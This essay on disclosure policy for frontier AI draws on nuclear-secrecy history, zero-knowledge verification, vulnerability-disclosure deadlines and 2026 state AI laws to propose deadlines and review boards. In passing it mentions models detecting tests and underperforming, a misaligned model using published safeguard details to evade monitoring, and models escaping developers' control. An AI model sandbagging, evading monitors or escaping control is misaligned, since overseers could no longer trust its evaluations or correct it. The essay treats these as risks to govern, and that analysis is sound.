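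On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page safety accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: a company's own monitoring, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors who receive everyone's reports. The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

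According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They would also aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January. They did not say when the auditors must finish.

The pledge does give the public reason to expect audits, which made silence informative in the earlier example. But without a finishing date, outsiders can't distinguish a suppressed report from an unfinished one. If half of the 1,000 audits were still under way and companies suppressed 80 percent of the adverse reports from the rest, silence would raise the probability of danger to only about 28 percent instead of 69.

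The auditors will also work for the companies they assess, much like the pollution auditors in Gujarat before the experiment. Under the accord, they will report to the board, not the public. Directors who learn of a danger can order the company to fix it, so the audits could make AI safer without better informing outsiders. The companies could easily tell the public more by naming their auditors, publishing the scope of each audit and setting a date for releasing at least a summary.

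### Assessors paid by the government

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests a different way to pay for audits. She objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. These private non-profits do long-term research for the government and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

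The centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't need AI companies' money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when independent assessors examine cloud computing services for government use. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and resources, but thinks this would be manageable because the centres already work for the Defense Department. She also wants the government to publish the criteria for becoming a "trusted partner".

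Her plan would probably make the NSA's verdicts more accurate. It would do less to inform the public, since the assessors would report to the same agencies that now keep the results secret. They would also depend on the Defense Department for most of their income. Publishing how often the assessors disagreed with the NSA would help outsiders without revealing any test questions.

### Three nuclear precedents

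Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1946 to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. By law, the commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". AI companies have never had such a duty to legislators. The committee sometimes used its position to educate the public. In 1957 it held open hearings on fallout, where scientists disagreed about the danger from nuclear tests, and it printed about 2,000 pages of evidence.

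But the committee's leaders wanted more bombs and reactors, and often pressed the commission to move faster. Because the committee shared the commission's aims, it was unlikely to defy the commission's 1954 request for silence about the irradiated Japanese fishermen. By the time Congress abolished the committee in 1977, critics thought it was too close to the industry it supervised.

The JASON group, founded in 1960, consists mostly of university scientists with security clearances who advise the government. In 2006 it reviewed secret research on how plutonium ages inside American warheads. It concluded that most types of plutonium core would last at least 100 years, compared with earlier official estimates of about 45 to 60. The government released an unclassified summary, which weakened the case for replacing the cores soon. Outsiders couldn't see the data, but they had more reason to trust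 the conclusion because most of the scientists had other jobs and nothing to gain from new warheads.

JASON's sponsors decide what the public may read. In 1967 four of its members wrote a classified study that argued against using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, partly because American bases there would be vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. The public first saw it in 2003. Sponsors can also stop asking for advice. In 2019 the Defense Department ended JASON's main contract, and the group kept working only because the National Nuclear Security Administration took over the contract. Liu names two organisations that have managed JASON for the government, the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, so her assessors could face the same problems.

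The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its statute forbids staff to reveal industrial secrets and other confidential information. Member states share the agency's costs, and an inspected country can reject particular inspectors but can't hire a different agency.

Before 1991 the inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme. Some of the work took place in other buildings at the same site, but the inspectors had no routine right to enter them. Roger Richter, an American inspector, resigned in 1981 and told the US Senate that Iraq could evade the inspections, but the agency's public conclusions remained reassuring. Its reports on the declared material were accurate, but they badly misled people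 who thought they covered all of Iraq's nuclear activity. Readers of the OpenAI investigation could make the same mistake if they forget which questions it did not cover.

The IAEA obtained wider inspection rights in the 1990s, and in March 2003 its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, publicly contradicted the US government. He told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. Both claims were correct. The US invaded Iraq less than two weeks later, but the public had heard an accurate assessment from people with access. ElBaradei could give it because his agency reported to many governments, and no single government could edit his statement.

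### Checking a secret without seeing it

Arms inspectors may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead when its owner won't let them learn the design. *A Zero-knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes comparing the object with a warhead that inspectors already believe to be genuine, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile.

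The test sends neutrons through each object to a grid of detectors. An ordinary image would reveal the design, so the owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. If 300 neutrons should reach one detector and 600 should reach another, the owner starts them at 700 and 400. A genuine warhead brings both to about 1,000, so the inspectors see a uniform grid and learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector brings it to 1,150.

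The owner could cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors choose at random which set to use on the trusted warhead and which on the other object. A cheating owner has at most a one-in-two chance of passing one round, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing ten. Glaser, Goldston and others successfully tested the method on arrangements of metal cubes in 2016.

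AI has a simple equivalent, which checks whether two models are the same. When an auditor tests a model, the company can publish a hash of the model's weights, just as Anthropic published hashes of its descriptions of software flaws. The hash tells the public nothing about the weights. If the auditor later hashes the weights of the model in use and gets the same string, the company has not swapped the model for another. Someone still has to confirm that the company's computers are running that copy, which takes either access or specialised hardware.

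A developer can go further and use cryptography to prove a test score without revealing the model's weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to prove that a model with a particular hash achieved a given result. Such proofs need far more computing than running the model, so they are hard to use on the largest models.

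Even a proof that took little compute would leave the main problem unsolved. Arms inspectors have a genuine warhead for comparison, but there is no standard dangerous model to compare others with. A proven low score could mean that the model is weak, that it detected the test and performed below its ability, or that the developer did not try hard to bring out its abilities. A mathematical proof of the score cannot distinguish these explanations, but an auditor might be able to by questioning staff and varying the test.

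Proof works much better for showing that a capability exists. In *Cheesecloth* (2023), Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues proved that they knew how to trigger real software flaws, including a famous one in the encryption program OpenSSL, without revealing how. Such a proof would have given outsiders much better evidence than Anthropic's hashes did about whether its undisclosed flaws were real. A company that could break an encryption system could also prove it by decoding a message that outsiders had encrypted, though this would reveal which system was weak. A company can therefore prove that its models are powerful without an auditor, but it still needs somebody to examine them if it wants to show that they are harmless.

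## When should secrets be released, and who should decide?

An auditor asks the public to trust conclusions about evidence the public can't see. Releasing the evidence lets people check it themselves, but it also informs rivals and attackers. The US government has faced this choice over nuclear weapons since 1945, and its experience gives some idea of the harms and benefits of each kind of release.

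### The Smyth Report

The leaders of the Manhattan Project began planning a public history of the bomb in 1944, more than a year before they used it. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, describes two motives. Vannevar Bush and James Conant thought citizens would need some basic facts to make decisions about atomic energy. General Groves wanted the roughly 500,000 people who had worked on the project to know that they could now discuss anything in the published history but had to assume everything else was still secret. He feared that without a clear boundary the secrets would leak out one by one.

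The first rules for declassifying nuclear information, written in the spring of 1945, determined what went into the Smyth Report. A fact could be included if it was already known, fairly obvious, or of "no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs". Basic physics passed this test more easily than chemistry, metallurgy or engineering. Readers therefore got the impression that physicists had built the bomb, although the two physics divisions at Los Alamos employed only about a fifth of its staff in August 1944. Wellerstein thinks it also mattered that the report's author, Henry Smyth, was a physicist. Histories of the bomb have had the same bias ever since.

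The report came out within a week of Hiroshima. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says Americans were astounded to learn that the government had secretly built an organisation comparable in size to the car industry. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on several historians, says the Soviets used the report as a guide to isotope separation methods, a checklist of problems to solve, and a primer for thousands of engineers.

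Groves had kept the technical details secret and released the general picture, which he expected newspapers to work out anyway. His critics thought the general picture was the valuable part, because a country that knew which methods had worked would waste less time on the others. The historian Michael Gordin considers the critics "more right than wrong". But the general picture was especially useful to the Soviets because their spies were supplying many of the details Groves had withheld.

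### What secrecy bought

Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees but passed on about 10,000 pages of its technical material. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall separately supplied the design of the implosion bomb, which uses explosives to squeeze a plutonium core. Having two sources reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American trick. Other spies provided plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

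The stolen design also helped the Soviets get around their shortage of high-grade uranium ore. The shortage made it slow and expensive to enrich enough uranium for a simpler bomb, but their low-grade ore was good enough for making plutonium, and the spies had shown them how to use plutonium in a bomb.

The historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, which would mean spying saved them two or three years. Gordin doubts that it saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he accepts that it greatly reduced their uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* supports Holloway's view, arguing that checking a design is easier than inventing one, which seems right.

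Complete secrecy would have delayed a rival's bomb by two or three years. Actual US secrecy probably delayed the Soviets much less. They had the implosion design in 1945 and still needed four years to build a bomb, largely because they had to build the plants and produce the plutonium. Publishing the design would not have removed that obstacle. Secrecy may have delayed countries without good spies for longer, but the young physicists in the Nth Country Experiment needed only about three years to design a credible bomb from public sources.

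Even a two-year delay can matter a great deal. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 and agreed in 1950, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans from intervening. If secrecy had delayed the Soviet bomb by two years, the delay would have justified some public ignorance.

The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked better against Americans than against the Soviets. Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut off its funding. His security staff hid the project from most politicians but failed to stop Soviet spies. The Soviets tested an implosion bomb in 1949, but the U.S. government did not officially disclose the principle of implosion until 1951, when prosecutors needed a witness to describe it at the trial of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg.

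### The files opened in 1993

On 7 December 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced that the US had conducted 204 unannounced nuclear tests. In *Openness*, O'Leary (1993) explained that officials had hidden the tests to keep the Soviets from monitoring them. But *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) reports that outsiders had already detected 111 of them, mainly because Riley Geary of the California Institute of Technology had searched earthquake records for them.

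The US had carried out 1,051 tests but announced only 847, so anyone who relied on official announcements had a count that was 19 percent too low. Adding Geary's detections raised the count to 958, which was still 9 percent too low. If one university seismologist could find more than half of the secret tests, the Soviets had probably found many of them too. Secrecy most misled those who took the official count at face value, including people living downwind. *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1993) noted that 36 of the secret tests had accidentally released radioactive particles, which people downwind had an interest in knowing.

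O'Leary also discussed experiments in which scientists injected 18 people with plutonium. Journalists had reported on them in 1986 and again in the weeks before her speech, so she mainly confirmed the story and promised to release the records. She said that, from what she had read, the patients could not have given informed consent by modern standards. The wider history was still unclear. O'Leary spoke of about 800 human experiments, while The Christian Science Monitor's *Tragic Fallout of Nuclear Testing* reported about 600 people.

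In June 1994, according to *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*, O'Leary also disclosed that the US had tested a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium. Outsiders had long argued about whether countries could make weapons from the plutonium in civilian nuclear fuel, and the disclosure gave them evidence. But she withheld about a fifth of the secret research on one kind of fusion because it might help someone build a weapon.

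These releases depended heavily on O'Leary. The Federation of American Scientists observed that her successors were more like her predecessors than like her. Her successors could not take back what she had published, but no rule required them to keep releasing information.

### Rules for old secrets

In 1997 a commission led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan tried to provide such a rule. Its *Summary of Findings and Recommendations* described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent the public can't see. About two million officials and a million people in industry could classify information, and agencies still held over 1.5 billion classified pages that were more than 25 years old.

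The commission wanted a law requiring officials to weigh the benefits of disclosure before they classified anything. Secrecy would end after ten years unless the agency renewed it in light of current risks, and after 30 years unless release would demonstrably harm someone or an ongoing government activity. The commission's members in Congress introduced a bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Managing Secrecy*, but it never passed. Twenty years later, in testimony posted by Unredacted, a witness who had also appeared before the commission said that most of its proposals had never been carried out.

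Presidents set some release deadlines on their own authority. Under section 3.3 of the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2010), historically valuable records automatically lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Officials can exempt some categories. Archivists must process declassified records before they become public, and agencies can withhold some on other grounds, such as privacy. David (2007), in *Two Steps Forward, One Step Back*, judged an earlier version of this system a mixed success, in which agencies finally reviewed many old records and declassified a fairly large share.

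Restricted Data, the special category for nuclear weapons information, has no such expiry date. In 1998 Congress ordered agencies to look for it before they released old files. A trained reviewer had to read every page unless the agency could certify that a series of files was "highly unlikely" to contain any. The U.S. Code's *Review of certain documents before declassification and release* (2025) also forbids the energy secretary to apply automatic declassification where it could release Restricted Data. A few sentences about a warhead can therefore delay the release of a large collection of papers on other subjects.

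Even the ordinary 25-year rule is far too slow for AI. If the NSA classifies a model's test results in 2026, the rule will not declassify them until the end of 2051. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would double 75 times before then.

### The on-and-off warhead count

The United States has no regular schedule for publishing the size of its nuclear stockpile. The Obama administration published it in 2010, the Trump administration stopped in 2019, and the Biden administration published it in 2021, refused for the next few years, and published it again in 2024. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues write in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026) that disclosure "largely depends upon the whims of the administration in power". Other countries have become more secretive. Britain stopped publishing several figures in 2021, and France announced the same policy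 in early 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025, since updated).

Keeping the size of the American nuclear stockpile secret hid very little, because outsiders could estimate it closely. The count released in 2010, 5,113 warheads, differed by only 13 from the best outside estimate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Slams Door On Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Transparency*. The count released in 2024 was 3,748 warheads as of September 2023. The Federation had estimated 3,708, which was about 1 percent too low.

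The Federation did worse on retired warheads waiting to be taken apart. It had estimated 1,336, but its *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* gives the true number as about 2,000. The government had been dismantling them unusually slowly, with only 69 taken apart in 2023. Outsiders could extrapolate the total from earlier disclosures because it was barely changing, but they missed the change in the rate of dismantling. AI capabilities change much faster than either number, so an outsider's estimate will go out of date soon after disclosures stop.

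Opponents of publishing the US warhead total say it helps adversaries, or that the US should disclose the number only if other countries disclose theirs. Korda replies in *Nuclear secrecy does not equal nuclear security, says analyst Matt Korda* that vague numbers encourage other countries to assume the worst and build more weapons. He seems to have the better argument, at least for a large arsenal, because knowing whether it holds 3,708 or 3,748 warheads is unlikely to help an adversary plan a war.

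Officials can also stop releasing a kind of information they once published. In 2006 the government published a summary of the JASON group's review of ageing plutonium. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the nuclear security agency blacked out an entire summary of a newer study on the same subject, although it was unclassified.

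### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have a much faster system, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker first, then publishes the details when the maker has fixed it or a deadline has passed.

The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally gives software makers 45 days to fix a reported flaw before making it public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives them 90. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team gives the maker only seven days.

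The deadline puts pressure on the maker to repair the flaw, since it otherwise has little reason to hurry while customers don't know they are at risk. Google said in 2020 that makers were meeting the deadline for about 98 percent of the flaws its team reported. In 2025 the team also began announcing the affected product and the deadline about a week after each report, without describing the flaw.

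This system suits a danger that one organisation can remove within weeks. A volunteer who maintains free software may be unable to handle hundreds of reports from an AI model, and software makers had fixed very few of the flaws Mythos had found when Anthropic announced them. Replacing a weak encryption method can take years. If a model gives good advice on making a dangerous virus, no fix would make it safe to publish that advice.

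### What AI laws require

Laws in California and New York, and a European code, now set deadlines for some disclosures by AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of these duties.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies publish | a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report with each new frontier model | a similar plan and similar reports | summaries of their safety plans and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risk |
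| Companies report privately | risks from internal use, every quarter; serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | risks from internal use, every quarter; serious incidents within 72 hours | full plans and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Companies may leave out | trade secrets and details that would endanger security or the public | much the same | sensitive security and commercial details |
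| Status in December 2026 | in force since January 2026 | takes effect in January 2027 | voluntary, but the EU has been able to enforce the law behind it since August 2026 |

California's rule on redactions is fairly good. A company that redacts something must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the original for five years. Readers at least learn that something is missing, and a regulator can later check whether the company was honest about its reason.

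However, the most informative reports are private. California's quarterly summaries go to the state's emergency services office, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on serious incidents, but with the companies' names removed and the information combined. An outsider could learn that several models had escaped their developers' control, but not which companies had built them.

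Both state laws also define a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold, so the laws might not require reports on them, though Anthropic publishes long documents about its models anyway. Outsiders have to estimate training compute, so they usually can't tell which models the laws cover.

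### Reporting on internal models

Charnock and colleagues noticed that none of these rules specifies what companies should tell the public about models they use internally. Their proposal covers any model that does "privileged tasks", such as conducting AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can also use it. They sort the information into four categories.

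| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Risks of disclosure | How to reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | scores on tests of research skill; share of computing that internal models use | reveals strategy or a new training run; prompts rivals to speed up | tell auditors first and the public after a short delay |
| Usage | which tasks models do; how long they work without human direction | reveals new ways of working; attracts criticism | publish a general summary and give auditors the details |
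| Safety measures | how the company monitors models; whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring | helps attackers or a misaligned model evade the safeguards | publish training methods but share details of safeguards privately |
| Governance | who has access; which uses the company forbids | embarrasses the company; gives rivals with similar faults an excuse | let outside reviewers report confidentially |

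One proposal is for companies to report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. If they published without delay, the latest figures would be 45 days old on average. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every four months, the best internal model could typically complete tasks about 30 percent longer than the latest published figure. Just as usefully, outsiders would know how old the figure was and could correct for it.

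Charnock and colleagues single out four questions for companies that won't answer every one. The four are which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The last is a good choice because a single number would help outsiders judge how much AI is already being used to build AI, and would be of little use to a thief.

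One weakness of the proposal, which Charnock and colleagues partly acknowledge, is that a company required to publish whatever it finds may decide not to look very hard. It would be better to require companies to run particular tests and publish the results, so that they can't avoid disclosure by not testing. Charnock and colleagues also think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their statements create a record that regulators can use against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement about an internal model will embarrass the company only if somebody eventually sees the model.

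### Publish the level, withhold the method?

Many of these arrangements roughly follow the rule that the level of a capability should be published promptly, and the method behind it late or never. Warhead totals are public in some years while warhead designs stay secret, and Project Zero names the product before it describes the flaw. The rule is attractive because it gives outsiders most of what they need to judge danger while withholding most of what rivals need. It works better for some secrets than others.

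Releasing a count of weapons works well if the arsenal is large, but badly if the arsenal is small and the country relies on others to overestimate it, as the US did in the late 1940s. The number also has to be a measurement, such as the count of confirmed Soviet launch sites in 1960, rather than a forecast like the one behind the missile gap.

The rule usually works for AI test scores too, since a score gives rivals little to build on. The company should commit to a list of tests in advance, or it will tend to publish only the flattering results. The main exception is a test of nuclear weapon design, where publishing a high score would itself help a bomb-maker.

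The rule works worst for mathematical weaknesses. In 2017 researchers led by a Czech university found that chips made by the German company Infineon were producing weak encryption keys. They told Infineon in February and the public in October, when they also released a tool for checking whether a key was affected. They planned to hold back the method for another two weeks, but the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out an attack from the announcement before the full paper appeared. People still needed the warning, because the affected chips were in about 750,000 Estonian identity cards and other products.

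Bernstein and Lange could do this because they knew from the announcement where to look. Groves's critics had made the same point about the Smyth Report. A better version of the rule would therefore depend on how much a fact shortens a rival's search, regardless of whether the fact is general or detailed. A warhead total barely shortens it, and a benchmark score shortens it only a little, but the name of a broken algorithm may shorten it from years to weeks.

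By this standard, Anthropic and OpenAI had a reasonable case for not naming the weak algorithms in December 2026, but a poorer one for withholding the dates of their discoveries indefinitely. They could write a dated account now, publish its hash, and release the text once the most important systems have moved to safer encryption. The officials who received their reports could then confirm the dates, which a hash alone can't do.

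### Dates, events and boards

A fixed date is useful because nobody has to agree to the release when the time comes. People can also learn from a company's silence, since a company that misses a known deadline probably has a reason. But one date can't suit every secret, and exceptions can defeat its purpose. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release all its records on the assassination of President Kennedy within 25 years, unless the president certified that release would do harm. When the deadline arrived in 2017, President Trump postponed the release of some records. He and President Biden extended the delay several times, and thousands of pages remained secret until 2025.

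Tying release to an event can fit the danger more closely than setting a date. A finder can publish a software flaw when the repair is ready, and an AI company could publish a training method when a rival has released an equally good model. But the event may never happen, or the organisation keeping the secret may be the one that decides whether it has. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, for example, a company would judge for itself whether a change was significant enough to report early, which is why their 90-day limit is essential.

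A board can consider each secret on its merits. The US government already has an appeals panel for classified documents, which has often ordered agencies to release more than they wanted to. But The IT Law Wiki lists the Departments of Defense, Justice and State and the CIA among the panel's members, so the agencies that keep the secrets also judge the appeals. The Kennedy records law created a more independent board of five private citizens, who could order the release of documents unless the president overruled them. By the time the board closed in 1998, the public collection had grown to more than four million pages.

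Boards have drawbacks for AI. Like auditors, board members would be another target for thieves and might come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Boards can also be slow. O'Leary said in 1993 that her department took 18 months on average to answer a freedom of information request. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would double four or five times.

The most promising arrangement is probably a short, fixed deadline for publication, with a board to hear requests for delay. A company or agency would publish the level of a capability within 90 days unless it persuaded the board that doing so would significantly help an attacker. Any delay would expire unless the board renewed it. Methods could stay secret until a specific event, such as a completed repair, or until a later fixed date, whichever came first. Whoever wanted secrecy would have to justify it, and the board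 would have to examine only the disputed cases.

Such a board would need a new law to have power over private companies, and the president would probably insist on the right to overrule it on national security. It could still give outsiders a much better idea of how many secrets were being kept, without revealing them, by publishing how many delays it had granted, for how long, and on what general grounds.
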